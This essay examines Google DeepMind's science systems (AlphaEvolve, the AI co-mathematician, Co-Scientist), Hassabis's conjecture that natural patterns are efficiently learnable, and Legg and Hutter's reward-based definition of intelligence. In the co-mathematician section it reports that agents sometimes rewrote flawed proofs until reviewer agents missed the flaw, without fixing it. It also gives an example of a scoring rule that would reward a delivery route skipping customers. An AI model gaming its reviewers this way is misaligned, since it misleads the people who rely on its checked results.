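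Hassabis could still argue that the extra emissions are temporary and worth accepting for technology that will eventually remove far more. This might prove correct, although only the emissions are certain. Google's experience also suggests that inventing a clean source of energy won't be enough. The company has plenty of money and knows how to buy wind and solar power, yet Brandt says its data centres are growing faster than grids are getting cleaner. She blames long waits for grid connections, supply-chain delays and regulation. A fusion plant would face many of the same obstacles, and CFS has already had to apply to connect ARC to the largest electricity market in the United States.

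## General models as research partners

Google DeepMind's best-known scientific successes came from narrow systems, so they are weak evidence about AGI. The company has also built three research systems on Gemini, its general model: AlphaEvolve, the AI co-mathematician and Co-Scientist. None of them is AGI. But if general intelligence helps science, today's general models should already do some things that AlphaFold can't, such as moving from one field to another or suggesting what to investigate.

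### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by a process that resembles natural selection. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a first program, usually a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. The user normally also provides an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. Gemini reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to them. The evaluator scores the new versions, AlphaEvolve adds the better ones to its population, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to fitness in evolution. Gemini can make many mistakes without doing much harm, because bad programs score low and die out.

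AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes Strassen's as the best method known until then. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying out its formulas.

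The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One of those it improved on was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. A computer can confirm that the arrangement works by measuring the distance between each of the 175,528 pairs, though this doesn't rule out an arrangement of 594 or more.

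The system has also been useful outside mathematics. It improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing errors in the detection of genetic variants by 30%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also improved a neural network for a standard problem in running electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's own figures, but in both cases a general model made a narrow one better. Hassabis needs this kind of evidence to argue that more general systems would produce more AlphaFolds.

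Google also uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs to schedule work in its data centres, recovering 0.7% of its worldwide computing power. Another AlphaEvolve change cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but it mostly fits this report's definition of a tool, because a person sets the goal and decides what to do with the finished program. It is easy to leave something out of the goal. For example, an evaluator that scores a delivery route only by its length would reward a route that skips half the customers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left out and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Much of the scientific judgement goes into the scoring rule, and AlphaEvolve can't help with a question that nobody can express as a scoring rule.

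### The AI co-mathematician

Mathematicians often begin without knowing exactly what they want to prove. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kind of open-ended work. The user discusses a problem with a coordinating agent, which proposes a research question and goals that the user must approve before work begins. The coordinator then gives each goal to other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents read the resulting reports, and the agents can't mark a report complete until every reviewer accepts it. If the reviewers keep rejecting the work, the coordinator tells the user and may ask for help.

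Marc Lackenby, an early user, tried it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, and mathematicians can define one by listing rules that the operations obey. The problem was to determine whether every finite group can be defined by a list of rules such that deleting any one rule would make the group infinite.

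The system set some agents to prove the claim and others to disprove it. The first report contained a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as wrong. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. Lackenby generalised the result and added examples, and a final round of review caught two minor errors. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the area.

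Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, ran a more controlled test using the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped to write the questions, describes them as problems a professional would work on or give to a very gifted graduate student. OpenAI helped to fund the benchmark, so it wasn't designed to favour Google. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers didn't see them. The co-mathematician solved 23 out of 48, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, solved 19%.

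This was a record in May 2026, but it was soon beaten. The comparison with Gemini is a little unfair, because Epoch normally limits how much text a model can generate and the co-mathematician had no such limit. The improvement probably came partly from the reviewers and the division of labour, and partly from using more computing power. On the other hand, the system is meant to work with a person, and the test didn't allow it to ask one for help.

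The reviewers are less reliable than AlphaEvolve's evaluators because they are language models too. Zheng and colleagues found that agents sometimes rewrote a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer see the flaw, without fixing it. In other cases, the agents and reviewers disagreed endlessly and the reasoning got worse with each round. Some mathematicians found the system less useful than Lackenby did. The system also writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so people still have to check them. An expert can need days to verify 20 pages that a system produces in minutes.

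The co-mathematician is somewhere between a tool and an agent. The user approves the goals and can interrupt at any time, but the agents may work for many hours and choose their own steps. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this means giving up some control, and that current models' judgement in unexpected situations is "far behind human capabilities and expectations".

### Co-Scientist and ideas that need experiments

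Mathematicians can remove most of the doubt about a proof by translating it into a formal language that a computer checks line by line. Other sciences have no equivalent, and still need the "real-world loops" that Hassabis spoke of in Dublin in October 2026. According to Cybernews, he added that the methods people invent while working on a famous mathematical problem can be worth more than the solution.

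This difference affects what kind of help a scientist needs. AlphaEvolve can produce thousands of bad ideas and still be useful, because it can score them all. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment can test only 12 ideas a year, so a machine that produces thousands of hypotheses is little use unless it can also pick out the good ones.

Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025, tries to do this by making hypotheses compete. A scientist describes a research goal in plain language. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third pairs the hypotheses in simulated debates and ranks them by the results, and a fourth combines and refines the winners. Two more agents group similar ideas and write the final proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system uses most of its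 computation to verify the hypotheses against literature and data.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their debates. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that ratings rose on average across 203 research goals the longer the system worked. But language models judge the debates, so a higher rating mainly shows that a hypothesis has become more convincing to a language model.

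Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random ranking would average 2.5, so the lead is very small. The test was also very small, and Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are necessary.

The laboratory results are more useful. Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat other diseases, including acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top candidates for leukaemia and picked five to test first. Several of the drugs and combinations it proposed killed leukaemia cells selectively, at doses that patients could plausibly receive. However, many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in people. Because experts chose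 which candidates to test, it is also hard to know how much the system contributed.

### The bacterial hypothesis

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns how genes spread between bacteria. Viruses called phages infect bacteria by attaching to them with a tail and injecting DNA from a protein shell. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, known as cf-PICIs, can build their own shells but not tails. A tail normally fits only certain bacteria, so biologists were puzzled to find the same cf-PICIs in several species. How they spread matters for medicine because mobile DNA can carry antibiotic resistance.

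José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent several years working out the answer but hadn't published it. The cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, and each tail gives them access to different bacteria. When Google asked the team to try Co-Scientist, they realised they should give it a question they had already answered, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later it returned a list of hypotheses with theirs at the top, the BBC reported in *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

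Co-Scientist didn't need access, because it had been given a 2023 paper by the team on how these elements steal phage tails, according to a *New Scientist* report that a reader quoted under Slashdot's *Google's AI co-scientist solved a 10-year superbug problem in two days*. When the paper was published, the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, but in different pieces, and that the system put them together.

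The critics are right that the hypothesis drew on earlier work, and the 2023 paper was a very large hint. But combining published findings is a large part of what scientists do, and Penadés's own team had the same findings. Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's several years is more misleading, because the team's years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, and Co-Scientist did none of those. The team also knew which question to ask and which papers were relevant, partly because they had already finished the work.

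One success doesn't show how often the system is right, either. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's assessment, examined the five highest-ranked hypotheses and found that some of the others had opened up new research in the team's laboratories. This is promising, and probably closer to how a scientist would use Co-Scientist on a question with no known answer.

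### Hassabis's Einstein test

Hassabis sets a much higher standard for scientific invention. In his proposed test, a system is given only the knowledge available in 1910 and has to arrive at general relativity. As in the bacterial test, the examiners already have an answer that the system hasn't been given. On whether current systems could pass, he told Manyika that "for now, the answer is clearly no".

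Many of the pieces of general relativity were in print by 1910. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had realised that a person in a closed box couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. To pass, a system would still have to build a new theory of gravity from these clues, which is a far bigger step than inferring a wider range of hosts from stolen tails.

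The test would be hard to run. A model that learned only from texts written before 1911 would have much less to learn from than Gemini, so it might fail for lack of data rather than creativity. Somebody would also have to tell it what to do. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity would supply the question, and Hassabis considers coming up with the question the hardest part.

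People supplied the questions for all three of Google DeepMind's systems. In the nearest case to an exception, another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, gave the co-mathematician several conjectures about a sequence of numbers. Its agents found that one was false in the two smallest cases, corrected it, and then produced a proof, which people were still checking. This is useful, but Hassabis has in mind a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers.

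Even so, Co-Scientist doesn't fit his forecast that hypotheses would come from human experts for the next decade or so. He co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the system, which is designed to supply hypotheses. The scientist using it is no longer the only source of ideas, but is still in charge of choosing the goal, selecting among the ideas and running the experiments.

### An independent test on unpublished research

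Google DeepMind built these systems and mostly chose how to test them, so outside evidence is valuable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web, but they couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

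The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed ideas close to the original authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

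The agents reviewed their own work surprisingly well. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never accepted the papers, and they found many of the faults that human experts later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Lackenby's proof was at a similar point when he read it, because a machine had found the gap but a person still had to work out how to fill it.

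Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced almost all the same failures. Neither model came from Google, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more capable models that have appeared since. Their results suggest that in 2026 a general model could be very good at carrying out a research plan and still be poor at judging whether the plan was working, but they don't show that AI can't do open-ended research.

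### When the toolmaker does the science

In October 2026 an *Economist* article, carried by Hindustan Times, observed that AI companies increasingly use AI to try to make scientific discoveries themselves, although they sell services to accountants without becoming accountants. OpenAI, for example, published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day. This differs from the tool framing, which suggests that companies build AI and scientists use it.

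Hassabis always intended to use AI for research as well as build it. Building the tool is fascinating, he told Mint, but "it's even more fascinating what you can do with those tools". AlphaFold is a good precedent for a company doing the research itself and still sharing the benefit widely, because DeepMind predicted the protein structures and gave them to everyone.

*The Economist* thought prestige and profit were part of the explanation, but the main reason was probably that science improves the models. Laboratories train them by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and they are running out of hard ones, so an unsolved theorem is ideal. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, calls science and mathematics "the playground, the grand challenges that we give to AI to drive innovation". These motives often lead to good science, but they favour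 questions whose answers are quick to check. Finding out whether a malaria drug works takes years, so it makes a poor training exercise, even though it would matter far more to most people than a better arrangement of spheres in 11 dimensions.

The companies are also attracting researchers who might otherwise have chosen which questions to study. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that many prominent mathematicians left for AI companies in 2026. Those who stay in universities can use some of the same systems. Google offers Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental service called Hypothesis Generation. It also made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

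Scientists who use a company's model, however, don't control it as they would their own instrument. The physicist Héloïse Stevance told *The Economist* that she trained an AI detector for supernovae with 15,000 examples and a laptop. No university department could train Gemini, so scientists who rely on it depend on Google's prices and its decisions about who may use it. They may have alternatives for some work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free, open-source system that is similar to AlphaEvolve and also works with models anyone can download. The system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, all of them problems that a computer could score.

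## The conjecture that natural patterns can be learned efficiently

Google DeepMind worked on proteins and weather because they seemed to have a structure that a program could learn. Hassabis suspects that nearly everything in nature has such a structure. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one. If the conjecture is right, AGI running on ordinary chips could in principle model anything from a cell to a galaxy.

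Hassabis explained his reasoning in a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo both faced far too many possibilities to check one by one. Each first used a great deal of computation to learn a model of the possibilities, then used it to search only the plausible ones. He thinks such models exist because natural things have survived some kind of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and the planets' orbits are the ones that lasted. He reasons that whatever survives isn't random, so it should have a pattern that a neural network can learn.

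Proteins support this argument quite well. Computer scientists have proved that in some simplified models, finding the lowest-energy fold is intractable in the worst case. But evolution tends to discard proteins that don't fold reliably, so the ones in our bodies are probably much easier than the worst case.

Fridman suggested that there might be a new complexity class, meaning a group of problems that need similar computing resources, for "learnable natural systems". Hassabis replied that he was already working on something like this with a few colleagues in his spare time, but he didn't define the class. By 2026 he was more cautious about the conjecture itself, telling Manyika that "maybe" a classical system could simulate or learn "most" natural systems. A single counterexample would refute a claim about every natural pattern, but not this weaker claim.

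### What efficient learning means

The standard definition of efficient learning comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) what machines could learn in a reasonable number of steps without anyone programming the answer. In his model, a learner sees random examples labelled with the correct answers and must produce a rule for predicting new ones. The rule may be wrong on a small share of new cases, ε. The learner may also fail to find a rule that accurate, with a small probability δ, because its examples could be unrepresentative. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of producing a rule that is right at least 95% of the time.

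The time this takes must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the problem size, n. For example, n² is polynomial, but 2ⁿ is not. When n goes from 50 to 100, n² quadruples, while 2ⁿ becomes about a thousand trillion times as large.

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the learner must be able to learn any rule in a whole class. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since a program with the orbit of Mars built in could "learn" it from no data. The conjecture therefore needs to specify which classes of patterns nature produces and how to measure their size.

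Valiant's definition also counts the time spent on training. This matters because Hassabis emphasises how much a system can do with computation done in advance. A model that answers instantly would still not meet the definition if its training time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

In the lecture, Hassabis suggested that the limits of classical systems could have implications for whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Factoring a huge number seems very hard, for instance, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

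Learning is a different task because the learner has to infer the rule from examples, but the two questions are related. Servedio points out that if P equals NP, there is an efficient learner for every rule that a reasonably small circuit can compute, because finding a rule that fits the examples is itself an NP problem.

AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures, however, is not evidence that P equals NP. The P versus NP question is about exact answers in the worst case, while AlphaFold gives approximate answers for proteins that evolution has already selected. Hassabis seems to agree, since he told Manyika that he suspects P does not equal NP and that his systems find approximately optimal answers.

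### An orbit and a secret key

A planet's orbit and a piece of cryptography show why some patterns are so much harder to learn than others. Servedio gives a formula for how many examples are enough if the learner can find a rule that fits all of them:

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of possible rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

Six numbers describe a planet's orbit around the Sun, including its size, its tilt and how stretched it is. If each number can take 1,000 values, there are 10¹⁸ possible orbits. Suppose the learner must predict whether the planet will be in the left or right half of a star map on a given date. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 100 × (41.4 + 4.6), or about 4,600 examples. Astronomers need far fewer, because each observation gives them two precise angles instead of just left or right. Three good observations are usually enough to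 work out all six numbers.

A keyed pseudorandom function is a program that combines an input with a secret key and returns a 0 or a 1. The same input and key always give the same answer, but the answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Any laptop can run one. A 128-bit key allows 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For these, the formula gives 100 × (88.7 + 4.6), or about 9,300 examples, only twice as many as for the orbit.

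So the function is hard to learn even with enough data. The examples contain the information needed to predict it, but the learner would have to find the key, or something equivalent to it. At a trillion keys a second, the search would take about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

The orbit is easier because a slightly wrong guess gives slightly wrong predictions, so a program can improve its guess a little at a time. With a good pseudorandom function, a key with one wrong bit predicts no better than chance, so there is no gradient leading to the right key. Hassabis told Fridman that neural networks are very good at following gradients "if there's one to follow".

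If the function really is pseudorandom, no efficient method can learn it. Suppose an efficient method could predict its outputs with 99% accuracy. On a truly random list of 0s and 1s, the same method would be right only about half the time, because the entries it has seen give no information about the rest. Testing the method on a few new inputs would therefore distinguish the function from a random list. By definition, no efficient program can do this for a pseudorandom function. Servedio notes that this holds even if the learner chooses which inputs to see.

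Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a leading candidate. Much of everyday cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP. In a lecture at Oxford, Valiant said that public-key cryptography wouldn't exist if every function were easy to learn from examples.

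Even simple rules can be hard to learn. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Michael Kearns and Valiant used similar assumptions to show that no efficient learner exists for finite automata, machines that only move between a limited number of states as they read their input.

This weakens another of Hassabis's arguments. He told Fridman that physics folds proteins in milliseconds, so a classical computer that mimicked the process should be able to predict the result. But a process that runs quickly can be infeasible to learn from its outputs. The laptop produces its answers in well under a millisecond, and an outsider can't learn to predict them.

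### Whether a laptop counts as nature

The conjecture in the lecture covers patterns "generated" in nature. A laptop also obeys physical laws, so its output could count as such a pattern. If it does, the conjecture is false, assuming one-way functions exist. Hassabis avoids this problem by limiting the claim. He told Fridman that it might not hold for man-made things or for abstract problems such as factoring large numbers, unless the numbers have some pattern that helps.

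This exception isn't circular in itself, because we can tell that people designed a laptop without first checking whether its output is learnable. But Hassabis then needs a reason to think that survival makes natural things learnable, and natural selection sometimes rewards being hard to predict. Some prey animals flee erratically, which makes them harder to catch. The parasites that cause sleeping sickness keep changing their surface proteins, so the immune system struggles to keep up. These cases aren't counterexamples to the conjecture, because they probably rely on chance rather than a hidden rule, and chance has no pattern to discover.

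Go, one of Hassabis's two main examples, poses a further difficulty because people invented it, so AlphaGo's success can't be due to the game's natural origin. He could reply that a pattern's structure matters, not its origin. But if "structure" just means whatever a neural network can learn, the conjecture becomes circular, reducing to the claim that learnable patterns are learnable.

Excluding man-made things would also make the conjecture less relevant to AGI. Hassabis hopes that AI will invent new materials and master economics, but a material nobody has made hasn't been shaped by survival in nature, and people designed much of the modern economy.

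### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Hassabis told Fridman that such systems "could be difficult to model" and treated them as an open question. How much they weaken the conjecture depends on what the learner has to predict.

A simple example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then about 0.54, then about 0.99. If the learner knows the general form of the rule but not the multiplier, it needs only two successive numbers to find it, since 0.84 divided by 0.3 × 0.7 is 4.

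The long-run path is harder to predict because an error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step. An error of one millionth makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps, and measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 more. A learner can still predict the long-run averages. For almost any starting number, x will be below 0.25 about a third of the time.

The obstacle here is that neither a quantum computer nor a superintelligence could recover information that nobody measured. It would be unfair to count this against the conjecture, as long as Hassabis claims only that the rule and the averages can be learned. Weather models have the same limit, so forecasters give probabilities for later days. Even the orbits of the planets, one of his examples of stability, are chaotic over tens of millions of years.

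### Quantum systems

Quantum systems are a greater threat to the conjecture. A full description of 50 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a thousand trillion, and each extra particle doubles the total. As Hassabis told Manyika, this is why physicists assume that classical computers can't model quantum systems in general.

Learning the rules of a quantum system can be much easier than tracking its full state. Physicists describe the rules with a Hamiltonian, which specifies the system's energy, including how strongly its particles interact. *Near-Optimal Learning of Quantum Many-Body Systems from Gibbs and Thermal Metastable States* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates these strengths from copies of a system in thermal equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within ε of the true values, a guarantee very similar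 to Valiant's. The number of copies required can grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

This algorithm uses some quantum operations, so it doesn't directly support a claim about classical learners. However, *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) treats learning a Hamiltonian as a task that classical computers can do efficiently. This favors Hassabis's conjecture, but knowing a system's Hamiltonian doesn't make it easy to calculate what the system will do.

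Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) also report a negative result in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, which studied whether neural networks can learn the overall pattern in data from certain physical systems. One system was the toric code, a grid of quantum bits with built-in checks for errors. Each error flips two checks, so the number of checks that report a problem is always even. On a grid with 49 checks, someone who looks at only a few of them can miss this rule when errors are frequent. The neural network failed to learn the rule once the error rate exceeded about 10.9%.

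Kumar and colleagues also proved that such patterns are hard to learn for any method that only looks at a few parts of the system at a time, and they argue that ordinary neural network training often works this way. But a person could find the rule by counting, because if odd and even totals were equally likely, 20 even totals in a row would have about a one in a million chance. A program that solves linear equations could find the rule without being told which checks to count.

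The result is therefore a limit on neural networks, at least as people usually train them, not on all classical algorithms. Hassabis tends to treat the two as the same. In the lecture he wrote of a "classical learning algorithm", but when he defends the idea in interviews he usually says a neural network could learn the pattern. The narrower claim about neural networks now looks doubtful for some physical systems.

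The broader version has a problem too. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which most computer scientists think a classical one can't do, so it could probably generate patterns that no classical learner can predict. Hassabis could exclude quantum computers, along with laptops, because people build them. The important question is then whether molecules or materials do anything comparable on their own, which is still unsettled. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) lists proving fundamental limits on how well learners can predict quantum dynamics as future work.

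In a bolder reply, Hassabis told Manyika that he doubts quantum theory is the whole story and suspects it rests on a simpler description that a classical system could model more easily. He could be right, but quantum theory has passed every experimental test so far, and the conjecture is much harder to believe if it requires the theory to be incomplete. He would do better to argue that most natural quantum systems are warm, noisy and relatively easy to learn.

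### Predicting nature and understanding it

Even if the conjecture is true, it might not give Hassabis what he wants. He told Fridman that he wants to build AGI to help scientists answer fundamental questions, but Valiant's definition of learning only requires accurate predictions about new cases from the same source as the examples.

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to the tides and to falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would get from accurate predictions to a general law like Newton's. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits well, even in systems that were not in its training data.

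Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have learned to predict these forces easily. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between sets of data. It seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even after training on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear. The experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a network has discovered Newton's law, though it doesn't rule out that a network could.

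In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same distinction about Valiant's model. He compares learning in this model to preparing for an exam by solving last year's problems. Einstein, by contrast, made predictions about phenomena unlike anything people had observed, and Aaronson considers finding a mathematical model of that sort of learning a major open problem. The learnability conjecture doesn't solve this problem, so it provides very little evidence about whether a system could pass Hassabis's 1910 test.

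Hassabis accepts part of this. When Fridman asked how well Google's video generator, Veo 3, understands the world, he said that predicting the next frames coherently is "a form of understanding". He compared it to a child's intuitive grasp of physics rather than a PhD student's ability to explain the equations. That seems fair, but answering his own questions about time and gravity requires the PhD student's kind of understanding.

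People can sometimes turn predictions into explanations. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a method in which a scientist uses a trained network to find possible patterns, then tries to state one precisely and prove it. Scientists can also have the AI search for a computer program, as AlphaEvolve does, because a person can read the result. In both cases the AI is clearly a tool, and the scientist does much of the understanding.

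AGI in Hassabis's sense would also be able to do the scientist's part. But the conjecture gives no particular reason to build AGI, because it applies to any classical learner, including narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

### What would confirm or refute the conjecture

More successes like AlphaFold wouldn't confirm the conjecture, because Hassabis chooses problems that already look learnable. His record is therefore weak evidence about the problems he passes over.

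A proof about a well-defined class of physical systems would be much better evidence, and Kumar and colleagues provide a small example. They consider long chains in which distant parts are nearly independent once you know what lies between them. A learner can study short overlapping sections and join the results. In a chain of 1,024 bits, a 20-bit section has about a million possible patterns, few enough to handle, while the whole chain has 2¹⁰²⁴. The sections only need to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, so the total work stays polynomial. This avoids the circularity because the condition is about how the parts of a system depend on each other, which physicists can check before they train anything. Hassabis's new complexity class would need a similar condition that covers far more of nature.

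Researchers could also test the conjecture by measuring how the number of steps needed to learn a system grows with its size. If a system of 10 particles takes 100 steps, one of 20 takes 400 and one of 40 takes 1,600, the growth looks polynomial. If they take about a thousand, a million and a trillion steps, it looks exponential. No finite set of measurements could settle the question, but consistent results across many unrelated systems, including ones chosen by sceptics, would be hard to dismiss.

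To refute the conjecture, someone would need to find a system that nobody designed and show, under standard assumptions, that no efficient classical learner can predict it. The system would have to follow a definite rule, and the difficulty couldn't come from chance or poor measurements. A cold quantum material seems the most likely candidate, though a cell that computed something like a pseudorandom function would also count. One such system would refute the 2024 version, but refuting the 2026 claim about "most" natural systems would require showing that such systems are common.

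A proof that P equals NP would support Hassabis's conjecture. One-way functions couldn't exist, so the laptop would no longer be a counterexample, and every rule that a small classical circuit can compute could be learned efficiently, whether or not it came from nature.

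## Reward-maximizing agents as a theory of intelligence

Legg's definition of intelligence requires a system to act, whereas Hassabis's conjecture is about predicting nature, which doesn't require action. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), published three years before DeepMind existed, Legg and his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, described intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other DeepMind researchers later argued that an agent could acquire general intelligence just by learning to collect reward. On this theory, AGI is an agent, and people can use it as a tool only if they control what it pursues.

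### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover people, dogs, chess computers and machines not yet built. Many of these can't follow verbal instructions, so Legg and Hutter used rewards to set goals, as a trainer does with treats. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and responds with an action. It always tries to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

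An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which the total can't exceed 1. Σ adds up the results for the infinitely many such environments that a computer could simulate.

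K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would get a weighted total of 0.225 + 0.003, or about 0.228. An agent that scored 0.6 and 1.0 would get 0.150 + 0.031, or about 0.181. The second agent has a higher average score, 0.8 against 0.5, but ranks lower because the simple environment counts for eight times as much.

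Legg and Hutter weight environments this way to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the weights are an assumption about which environments matter, and the problems people most want solved are rarely simple.

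Υ measures generality rather than usefulness, so it also ranks narrow systems very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. For the same reason, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's most useful scientific system, would have almost no intelligence under this definition, which comes from the company's own chief AGI scientist.

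An agent scores higher if it plans ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will always rest, even though climbing and sliding earns 0.25 over the first two steps and resting twice earns only 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05.

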